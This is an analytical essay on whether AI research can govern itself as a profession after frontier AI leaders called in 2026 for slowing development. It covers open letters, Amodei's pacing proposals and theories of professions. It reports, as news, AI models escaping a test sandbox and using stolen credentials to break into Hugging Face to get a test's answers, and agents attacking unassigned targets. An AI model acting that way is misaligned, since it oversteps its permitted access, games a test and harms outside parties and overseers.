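# Self-governance by the AI research community when its leaders call for slowing deployment

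## What AI's leaders have asked for, and whom they have asked

In professional self-governance, members of an occupation, rather than the state, write the rules for their own work and discipline those who break them. Physicians and lawyers in many countries govern themselves at least partly in this way. In artificial intelligence, the term covers looser practices, from one researcher's refusal to work on a project to an agreement among rival companies about how fast to build.

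Since 2023, prominent AI scientists have warned that the technology is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. By 2026 the heads of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, were saying much the same. On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their statements raise the question of whether an occupation should set its own rules when its leading members say its products are arriving too fast. Five days after these endorsements, Karpf (2026) asked nearly the same question in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He answered no, arguing that outside monitoring of a rich industry fails unless a government enforces it.

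Any answer depends on what the leaders asked for and whom they asked. Their requests differ a great deal, but reporters and opponents have tended to treat them as the same.

### Four levels of self-governance

People who work on AI can govern themselves as individuals, as a scholarly community, as companies or as an industry.

An individual researcher can turn down a project, resign or warn the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public statement that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the phrase alongside statements that the executives made a few days later. A resignation can start a debate, as Coxon's did, but it does not stop the training run. Speaking up is harder for employees who want to keep their jobs. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI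 staff published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter seeking whistleblower protections at the leading firms. Axios reported that the letter followed the departure of several safety leaders from OpenAI and a controversy over exit letters that the company made employees sign.

The scholarly community consists of researchers in universities and companies who share journals, conferences and a sense of which experiments are acceptable. Biologists used their authority as a community in the 1970s, when they halted some experiments with recombinant DNA. This authority depends on reputation and access to publication, so it has less influence on a company that doesn't publish its results.

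A company can hold a model back, cancel a training run or bind itself to a published safety framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A chief executive can give such an order in an afternoon, but it does not bind competitors, who may use the delay to catch up.

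An industry governs itself when its companies agree on common standards or a common limit. Such an agreement covers competitors, but competition law may forbid it because rivals are agreeing to restrict what they make.

One person can act at several of these levels. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed an employees' letter that bound nobody. In September he committed his company to a specific measure and proposed others for the whole industry.

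### Stopping, pausing and pacing

Stopping a kind of AI development means ending it with no plan to resume. Pausing means halting a defined kind of development or deployment until a date arrives or a condition is met. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

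Suppose a company needs twelve months to get from its present model to one with some dangerous ability. A six-month pause on training would delay that model until month eighteen, but safety researchers would have no new models to examine during the pause. Halving the pace would delay it until month twenty-four and give researchers a series of intermediate models to study along the way. Amodei gives a similar reason for preferring to go slower. He regards current models as a rich source of evidence about how training goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

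Pacing is harder to check. An outsider can, in principle, tell whether a company has trained a model above a stated size during a stated six months. Checking whether the company is improving its models at half the speed it could have managed requires a measure of capability and an estimate of what it would otherwise have done. The day after Amodei's September essay, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it was not yet clear whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

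### Development and deployment

Developing a model means training and improving it, while deploying it means putting it to use, either with the public or inside the company that built it. A company can hold back a public release without slowing development.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an example of a model that a company built and then withheld. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic limited access to selected partners, which slowed the model's spread, although the capability already existed.

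Withholding a model from release keeps outsiders from misusing it but does much less to prevent harm the model causes from its developer's own machines. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one model was newly on the market and the other was a more capable internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. A rule about public release would not have covered the prototype. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause model training.

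Use inside the company also matters because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. This can happen entirely with models that no customer ever sees. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude, its family of models, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

Amodei's own requests moved from deployment to development over the summer. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release. By September he wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improved their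 models. The main public calls by AI's leaders that would slow anything are also aimed at development, so the common description of their warnings as calls to slow deployment fits those calls rather badly, though it fits the June proposal well.

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the institute soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers.

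The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. It would not have affected existing products or most AI research. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose one.

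The signers held that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", yet they gave those leaders the first chance to act. The institute explained this by saying that the companies would themselves like a pause but felt pressure from competitors to keep going. Economists call this a collective action problem: each party does better by going ahead, though all would be better off if they all held back. A joint public commitment would relieve the pressure. The letter was a request for self-governance by the industry, with government action as the fallback.

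The laboratories did not pause. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited hearings in the US Congress, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and a coming summit in Britain. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained that the companies admitted a slowdown might be needed but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed.

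Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In his September 2026 essay, he asked what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI on them would have been like doing human psychology with bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But the letter's signers also wanted time for governments to set up regulators, auditing and liability rules, and that work did not depend on how capable the models were.

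On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the second statement of that year, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) recorded that leaders from Meta had not signed.

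The sentence did not call for a slowdown, set a deadline or name an addressee. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, valued it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as a way to create common knowledge, since nobody could claim after May 2023 that only outsiders worried about extinction. Signing also required little of the company heads, because they made no promise that they could later break.

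### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The next large call again came from outside the companies. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support.

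Axios reported in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* that more than 800 people had signed at the launch, and the institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015 signatures. The first signers included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The list of prominent signers that Hardin (2026) gave for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* included no head of a frontier AI company.

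This call counts as a pause by the definition above because it has conditions for ending, but those conditions might take decades to meet or never be met. It also concerned a kind of system that did not yet exist, so a company could comply for some time without changing anything. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it amounted to requiring adequate safety measures. Sriram Krishnan, a technology adviser in the Trump administration, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

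The signers did not say who should enforce the prohibition, and critics objected to this. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that any real version would need a global body with enormous power, which he thought worse than the danger. He also could not see how existing research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had settled the legal definitions. His reply works as a defence of stating a goal early, but Ball had a point about implementation, because a company that wanted to comply could not work out from the statement which training run to cancel.

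### The employees' letter of July 2026

Anthropic wrote on 4 June 2026 that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI innovation.

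*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signers on the first day and more than 1,200 soon afterwards. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. According to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

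The signers argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option to buy time. But they said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow all frontier development together. Their one request was that the US government support joint work among countries on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

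The signers wanted a way to slow AI development put in place, with the decision to use it left for later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some of the coverage missed this. ABC7 Los Angeles (2026) ran a wire story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which opened by reporting that senior staff were urging Washington to slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

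Individual signers went further in the comments they attached. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Schulman's comment is the closest the published letter comes to arguing for self-governance, but it is his own opinion and not part of the text that more than a thousand people signed.

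### Amodei's essay and the replies of 12 September 2026

Six weeks later Amodei dropped his condition. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in an essay published on 12 September. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

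He proposed three steps and did not insist on their order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this, Amodei noted, is "legally challenging" and will need government support.
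3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) summarises how he ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, seemed most feasible to him. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

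Amodei set no end date, but he limited how much the democracies could slow down to the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones. If they gave up more than that, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead without any pacing. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on an estimate of Chinese progress, and the companies that would have to slow down are among those making the estimate.

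The replies came the same day. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and also rents it data-centre capacity, wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right". At 12:30 pm Eastern time, Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. Hassabis wrote that evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

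Berkowitz's description of the day as one on which industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves" is an overstatement. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which lets outsiders watch a company's pace but does not by itself reduce it. In the replies Berkowitz quoted, none of the three men offered a rate, a date or a model his company would hold back.

| Call | Who made it | What was to slow | For how long | Who was to act |
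|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | AI academics, technology executives, public figures | Training of models above GPT-4 | At least six months | AI laboratories; governments if they failed |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; leading scientists | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nobody named |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders, artists | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named; a prohibition implies states |
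| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of frontier AI companies | Nothing yet; tools for pacing automated AI development | No term | US government, with other countries |
| September 2026, Amodei | Amodei; Altman, Musk and Hassabis in support | Rate of improvement in capabilities | No fixed term | Companies singly, companies together, governments |

Only the March 2023 letter and Amodei's essay asked the companies themselves to act, with the state expected to step in where voluntary action was not enough. On 12 September Anthropic's executives pressed for state action, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, followed the essay by calling for a national testing law that included the power to block unsafe models. In November Amodei set out principles for such legislation and described the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily in the meantime.

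The leaders and their critics disagree about how much has to wait for government. On the night the essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for Washington. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know it had been a bid for regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but Amodei thinks that some of the agreements needed to slow the whole frontier will require the government's help.

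## Why some occupations govern themselves, and whether AI research is one of them

Most workers answer to a customer, an employer or an inspector who can tell whether they have done the job properly. Physicians and lawyers have persuaded the public that outsiders often can't tell, and that other physicians and lawyers should judge much of their work. Sociologists have long asked how some occupations gained this privilege and how they use it. Their research offers a way to decide whether AI research could govern itself as a profession does. A profession here means an occupation with specialised knowledge, a duty to the public and recognised control over who may practise and how.

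### Licence, mandate and the bargain

Everett Hughes, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, divided the privilege into a licence and a mandate, which Schneewind (2024) explains in *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, a manual for historians. An occupation has a licence when society lets its members do work that others may not do, such as surgery, and charge for it. Where the licence is strong, only fellow members decide who is qualified and whether the work is good. An occupation has a mandate when its members can also tell everyone else how to act and think about the matters they work on, as doctors do with what people eat and drink.

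Licence, in Hughes's sense, is wider than legal permission. Before the American Civil War, the captain of a Mississippi steamboat was formally its master but did not dare question the pilot, because only the pilot knew how to get past the snags and sandbanks. Schneewind quotes Mark Twain's memory of an aged captain standing silent while a pilot of eighteen steered towards what looked like certain destruction. This deference began as a custom, and United States law later forbade pilots at work to heed anyone else's commands.

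AI researchers have more of a mandate to advise society about their work than an exclusive licence to do it. Governments ask them how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, and the open letters of 2023 and 2026 carried weight because of who signed them. But the law doesn't reserve AI research for qualified people, and anybody who can pay for the computers may train a model.

*The professions in America today* (Gardner and Shulman, 2005) describes the relation between a profession and society as a compact in which professionals receive prestige and a measure of autonomy in return for serving society disinterestedly. The argument for such a compact is that outsiders cannot judge the work themselves. Neither a patient nor a legislator, for example, can tell whether a surgeon chose the right operation. The state could hire inspectors, but they would need to know as much as surgeons do. It is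 cheaper to let surgeons supervise each other, provided that they promise to be competent, put the public first and discipline members who don't. But people who cannot judge the work will also struggle to judge whether the profession is keeping its promise.

Eliot Freidson, who studied American medicine, made this weakness central to his theory. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) sets out his account of how an occupation gains autonomy. The occupation first shows that its work is reliable and valuable, usually through training requirements, an association, a code of ethics and some control by peers. It can do nearly all of this alone, but only society can grant the autonomy, through law. American physicians received theirs around 1910, when the Flexner report exposed the gap between medical knowledge and ordinary practice. Organised medicine got monopoly-like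 powers in exchange for a promise to close that gap.

According to Freidson, the public grants an occupation this autonomy because it believes the occupation puts service first, whether or not it does. Nobody outside the profession can then discipline its members, so the profession can become lax unchecked. Freidson wrote that medicine's autonomy had led to "insularity and a mistaken arrogance about its mission in the world". He blamed the arrangement rather than the people medicine recruited.

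Freidson also distinguished the autonomy that society grants from the freedom that some occupations have by default. Cab drivers and lighthouse workers directed their own work because too few people were interested in it to interfere. AI research now interests almost everyone, but most of its freedom is still the default kind. No legislature granted that freedom in return for a promise, so AI researchers can't defend it by arguing that they have kept their side of a bargain.

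### The rival reading: autonomy as market control

George Bernard Shaw called the professions a "conspiracy against the laity", a phrase Gardner and Shulman quote in an otherwise sympathetic essay. Magali Larson developed a similar theory in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), describing the rise of the professions in England and the United States as a collective project to turn scarce expertise into protected markets and middle-class status.

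The project worked by tying formal education to desirable jobs. Once a job required a course that the profession controlled, the profession could limit the number of competitors. It also needed the state to guarantee this requirement, because customers in an open market might not accept that certified practitioners were better. Physicians fought homeopaths for years over this protection, and Larson found that demonstrably superior knowledge did not settle the fight.

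In *Professions Today* (2018), Larson kept the core of the theory but acknowledged that she had oversimplified by treating each profession as a unified actor from the start. Its leaders first had to create that unity. She also thought she had been right to stress that professionals value their work for its own sake. A physician, for example, may want both a good income and healthy patients.

The public-service reading and the market-control reading predict many of the same institutions. An entrance examination, for example, keeps out incompetent people and also raises the incomes of those who pass. The two readings differ more in what they predict about discipline. A profession that keeps its promise to serve the public has to look for incompetent members, even when their work has caused no scandal. A profession that mainly protects incomes has little reason to investigate well-paid colleagues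 in this way, though it may expel a member whose scandal threatens its reputation.

The income motive is weaker for individual AI researchers than it was for nineteenth-century physicians. Larson noted that information technology specialists earn high salaries even though they cannot easily claim the public esteem of an established profession. They do not need a protected market while employers compete to hire them. It is more natural to suspect the companies of self-interest, as David Sacks did when he warned of regulatory capture.

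Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* shifted attention from an occupation's customers to its rivals. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on Abbott's work, quotes his argument that abstract knowledge sets professional rivalry apart. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, but only an occupation with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine took over alcoholism and hyperactivity in children. Abbott used the word "jurisdiction" for the territory an occupation defends. Social workers and psychiatrists, for example, fought over the right to treat people with mental illness.

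AI research is strong by Abbott's measure because its methods apply to translation, diagnosis, programming and many other tasks. It has also entered a contest over who should judge whether an AI model is safe. The candidates include the people who built the model, outside evaluators, security specialists and government inspectors. When Amodei and Altman offered evaluators access to their companies, they gave up a little of their control over that judgment. Abbott explained how occupations win and keep control, but winning it does not show that an occupation will use it well or deserves to govern itself.

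The bargain suggests five tests that an occupation should meet before the public relies on its self-governance:

1. **A defined body of members.** The public has to know who made the promise and whom it binds.
2. **An agreed standard of good practice.** Without one, a disciplinary panel cannot tell misconduct from an unusual choice.
3. **A duty that outranks the employer.** Members who must obey their company on every point cannot promise to put the public first.
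4. **Power to exclude.** The occupation must be able to stop a member from doing the work.
5. **A record of using that power.** This guards against the laxity that Freidson described.

### Who belongs, and what counts as good work

The fullest comparison of AI with medicine is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked medicine's common aims, long-established norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

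The clearest difference between medicine and AI research is membership. A medical register lists who may practise. AI developers come from many disciplines with different histories and obligations, and Mittelstadt thought that treating them as a single vocation was an oversimplification. The 1,200 signers of the July 2026 letter all worked at frontier AI companies, and those companies, rather than a professional body, decide who works there.

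This difficulty may be smaller than it looks. A profession need not include everyone in its field, just as not everyone who works in a hospital is a physician. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes that only the person who signs off certain AI systems should belong to a regulated profession. Mittelstadt himself suggested starting with developers of high-risk systems. He was also writing about all uses of AI, from insurance to criminal sentencing. The most capable models now come from a handful of companies, so it would be easier to draw a boundary around the people who build them than around the whole field, though nobody has done so yet.

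An agreed standard of practice would be harder to produce. Medicine built its standards over centuries, often after disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. In the United States, abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study and other research led to a federal law in 1974 and to the Belmont Report in 1978. These standards gave physicians a benchmark for judging negligence, though Mittelstadt grants that they did not entirely prevent it.

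This history also weakens the comparison as an argument against AI, because medicine once lacked some of these advantages. Physicians in 1847 had no detailed modern code, and American physicians won their autonomy more than sixty years later. An occupation that lacks professional norms today may still develop them. But physicians learned slowly from harms they could usually trace to a treatment or an experiment. Mittelstadt points out that AI developers may never learn how their design choices affected distant people, and that often nobody fully understands a system or can trace a fault to one person.

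The abstraction that strengthens AI research in Abbott's contests also makes a common standard harder to write. Physicians serve the health of patients, a goal narrow enough to support detailed rules. A method for training neural networks can be used in a hospital, an advertising system or a weapon. Principles broad enough to cover all three rely on words such as "fairness" and "dignity", whose meanings people dispute in good faith, so developers can accept the same principles and still disagree about what to build.

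The dangers that AI's leaders now stress might allow a more precise standard than fairness does. For example, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A panel of peers could ask whether the people in charge had isolated the test properly, just as a medical board can ask whether a surgeon followed accepted procedure. But the panel would need an accepted level of isolation to judge the test against. Mittelstadt found no well-defined standard of care even in software engineering, the closest older occupation. The one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 sets no standard for judging a particular experiment.

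### Whom an AI researcher serves

A solicitor who works inside a company has, in effect, one client, and that client pays the solicitor's salary. In England and Wales, the solicitor must still put the principles that protect the wider public ahead of the client's interests when the two conflict. NiFhaolain and colleagues cite this example and suggest the same order of duties for the AI profession they propose. A company that dismissed a member for carrying out a protected duty could face a claim for wrongful dismissal.

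Computing societies also ask their members to put the public first. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, makes the public good the primary consideration in its code of ethics. The engineers' association IEEE asks members to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the AI field's own society, adapted its code from the ACM's.

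A researcher who objects to an order can cite these promises, but they do little to protect the researcher's job. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and that people who put the public first often face serious personal consequences. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, likewise found that an engineer has very few ways to expose unethical work. In 2024, OpenAI employees asked for whistleblower protections, which are part of what the solicitor already has.

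*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes a small study of how developers see their duties. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed developers and managers at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, a field they chose because they expected ethics to get more attention there. Some participants worried about ethical questions but had no clear way of dealing with them. One interview excerpt on responsibility reads, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Three firms cannot represent the field, and none was a frontier AI company, but the excerpt shows how easily people can treat meeting a deadline as their duty when nobody has spelled out what else they are responsible for.

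Medicine has faced a similar problem. By the 1980s, critics such as the sociologist John McKinlay argued that physicians were losing control over their work as they became employees of large organisations. Freidson replied, in Wolinsky's account, that physicians still took orders only from other physicians, so the profession as a whole had kept its autonomy. Someone could defend AI research in the same way, since Hassabis and Amodei were both researchers before they ran companies. But a chief executive who was once a researcher still has to answer for the company's finances and competitive position, and Musk and Altman built their careers mainly as entrepreneurs.

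Larson's comparison of medicine with engineering fits AI better than Freidson's reply does. Nineteenth-century engineers had at least as good a claim to scientific knowledge as physicians did, and demand for them far exceeded supply. But engineers depended on large, powerful employers, while physicians sold their services to many unorganised patients. Larson thought this difference made it harder for engineers to build as strong a profession. Frontier AI researchers depend on even fewer employers, because few companies can afford the computers they need.

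### What the computing societies can enforce

A medical regulator can bar a physician from practising. Mittelstadt notes that the ACM and IEEE have no formal sanction beyond expulsion, which does not stop a person from working, because software engineers in most countries need no licence. The same is true of AAAI, so a researcher expelled from all three societies could still work at an AI company.

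Codes might still work by persuasion. McNamara and colleagues tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who had to make decisions in ethical dilemmas from software work. Corrêa and colleagues report that the experiment found no evidence that the ACM code influenced those decisions. The experiment did not test whether a code would influence people if breaking it could end their careers.

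Research on other occupations helps to fill that gap. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, that found codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This finding counts against the present codes in computing, but it supports the idea that a better-enforced code could change what AI researchers do.

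Corrêa and colleagues accept most of Mittelstadt's comparison and draw a stronger conclusion from it. They ask who could be held to ethical standards while programming remains an unregulated occupation in many countries. They want AI to follow bioethics, where public argument about medicine and research eventually led to binding law. Mittelstadt also calls for enforceable rules, but he warns against treating AI's problems as the failings of individuals. Developers work within limits their employers set, so he thinks the ethics of the business matters too. A professional code could be used to discipline an engineer for hiding a test result without affecting the company's decision to rush the product.

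Ní Fhaoláin and Hines give reasons to think self-regulation can still be worth having. A professional body can amend its code much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which matters in a field that changes every few months. They also cite four professional communities in Britain that built up self-regulation without any statutory framework, but add that the state has increasingly stepped in where self-regulation failed. The most severe sanctions also depend on the state. In the regulated professions that NiFhaolain and colleagues describe, a judge usually hears the case before a member loses the right to practise.

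### What the conferences can enforce

AI researchers have more control over publication than over employment. Hughes distinguished professionals, who serve clients who cannot handle a problem alone, from scientists, who have to convince colleagues. The AI community inherited the scientist's form of control. Its leading conferences decide which papers count as important work, and a record of accepted papers helps a young researcher get a job.

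The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, began to use this control for ethical purposes in 2020, when it required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. The next year it replaced this statement with a checklist of questions about the research. Reviewers can flag ethical problems in a paper for ethics specialists, who advise the people deciding on acceptance. Those deciding can demand changes or reject the paper.

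In 2020 the organisers received more than 9,000 submissions and rejected only a handful on ethical grounds. This does not prove that the review was lax, since some authors may have dropped doubtful projects because they expected questions, and most machine learning papers concern methods with no obvious victim. But it is still little enforcement, and a rejected author loses one publication, whereas a medical board can end a career.

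The timing of the review matters more than the number of rejections. A hospital's ethics committee examines an experiment on patients before it begins and can forbid it, whereas conference reviewers see AI research after the researcher has trained the model and collected the results. If they reject the paper, the model still exists, and the researcher can post the paper online the same day. Conference review can protect people from a harmful publication or discourage similar projects, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

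### A researcher who never submits a paper

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company trains models for use inside the company, publishes nothing and belongs to no professional society. To meet a deadline, the researcher skips a safety test that most specialists elsewhere would consider essential. The researcher has no paper for NeurIPS to reject and no ACM membership to lose. Specialists at other companies cannot criticise the decision because the work is secret. Colleagues may object, but a manager, who may have set the deadline, decides whether the objection counts.

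By contrast, a hospital physician who publishes nothing still needs a licence, and a patient or colleague can complain to a medical board that the hospital doesn't control. The board may be slow or lenient, as Freidson's account would suggest, but its authority applies to anyone treating patients, whether or not they publish research.

The unreleased OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in came from internal work, and the researchers whose work most needs checking have commercial and security reasons not to publish it.

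Peers could still put pressure on the secretive researcher in other ways. Skilled people move between companies and care what their peers think of them. They can also refuse work together, which is safer than refusing alone. Mittelstadt found some hope in the staff protests at Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its employees. No professional body took part. The employees had influence because Google needed their skills and could not easily replace them all.

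That influence may not last. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, and as AI systems take over more of the research, a company will need fewer people to build its next model, and a refusal by those who remain will do it less harm. A code of professional conduct binds human members because they can lose a licence or a reputation, which the AI systems that replace them don't have.

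## Does a call for outside restraint show that the field cannot restrain itself?

When the heads of the frontier AI companies asked for help in slowing down, critics took the request as an admission that the field cannot govern itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. An occupation should govern itself only if it can recognise the public dangers of its work and hold its members back from them.
2. The leaders of AI say that the present pace is dangerous.
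3. They also say that no company will slow down alone.
4. So the public should not trust the field to set its own pace.

The leaders have given plenty of evidence for the second premise. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The third premise comes from the July letter, whose signers wrote that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

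Karpf (2026) concluded in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the industry to rein in its own excesses, because Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". In his longer essay, Karpf compared Amodei's plan for voluntary evaluators with the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

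The same statements can also be used to argue that the field can restrain itself. A self-governing occupation needs members who will speak up about dangers that outsiders can't see, even when silence would pay better. Courts give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such things. Many AI researchers have jobs and shares whose value depends on rapid progress, so when they warn that progress is too rapid, they show the conscience that self-governance needs. Hubinger, for instance, gave his estimate while working for one of the companies it reflects on.

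Both arguments can be right about the same people. The first premise requires the ability to recognise a danger and the ability to hold back from it. The warnings are good evidence of the first ability but little evidence of the second, because a person can see a danger clearly, warn about it sincerely and still keep adding to it. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience but thinks it gives way to commercial ambition, since Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

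### Would a regulator judge the danger better?

Even if the first premise is true, it doesn't settle who should govern an occupation, because one that governs itself badly might still do better than the available regulators.

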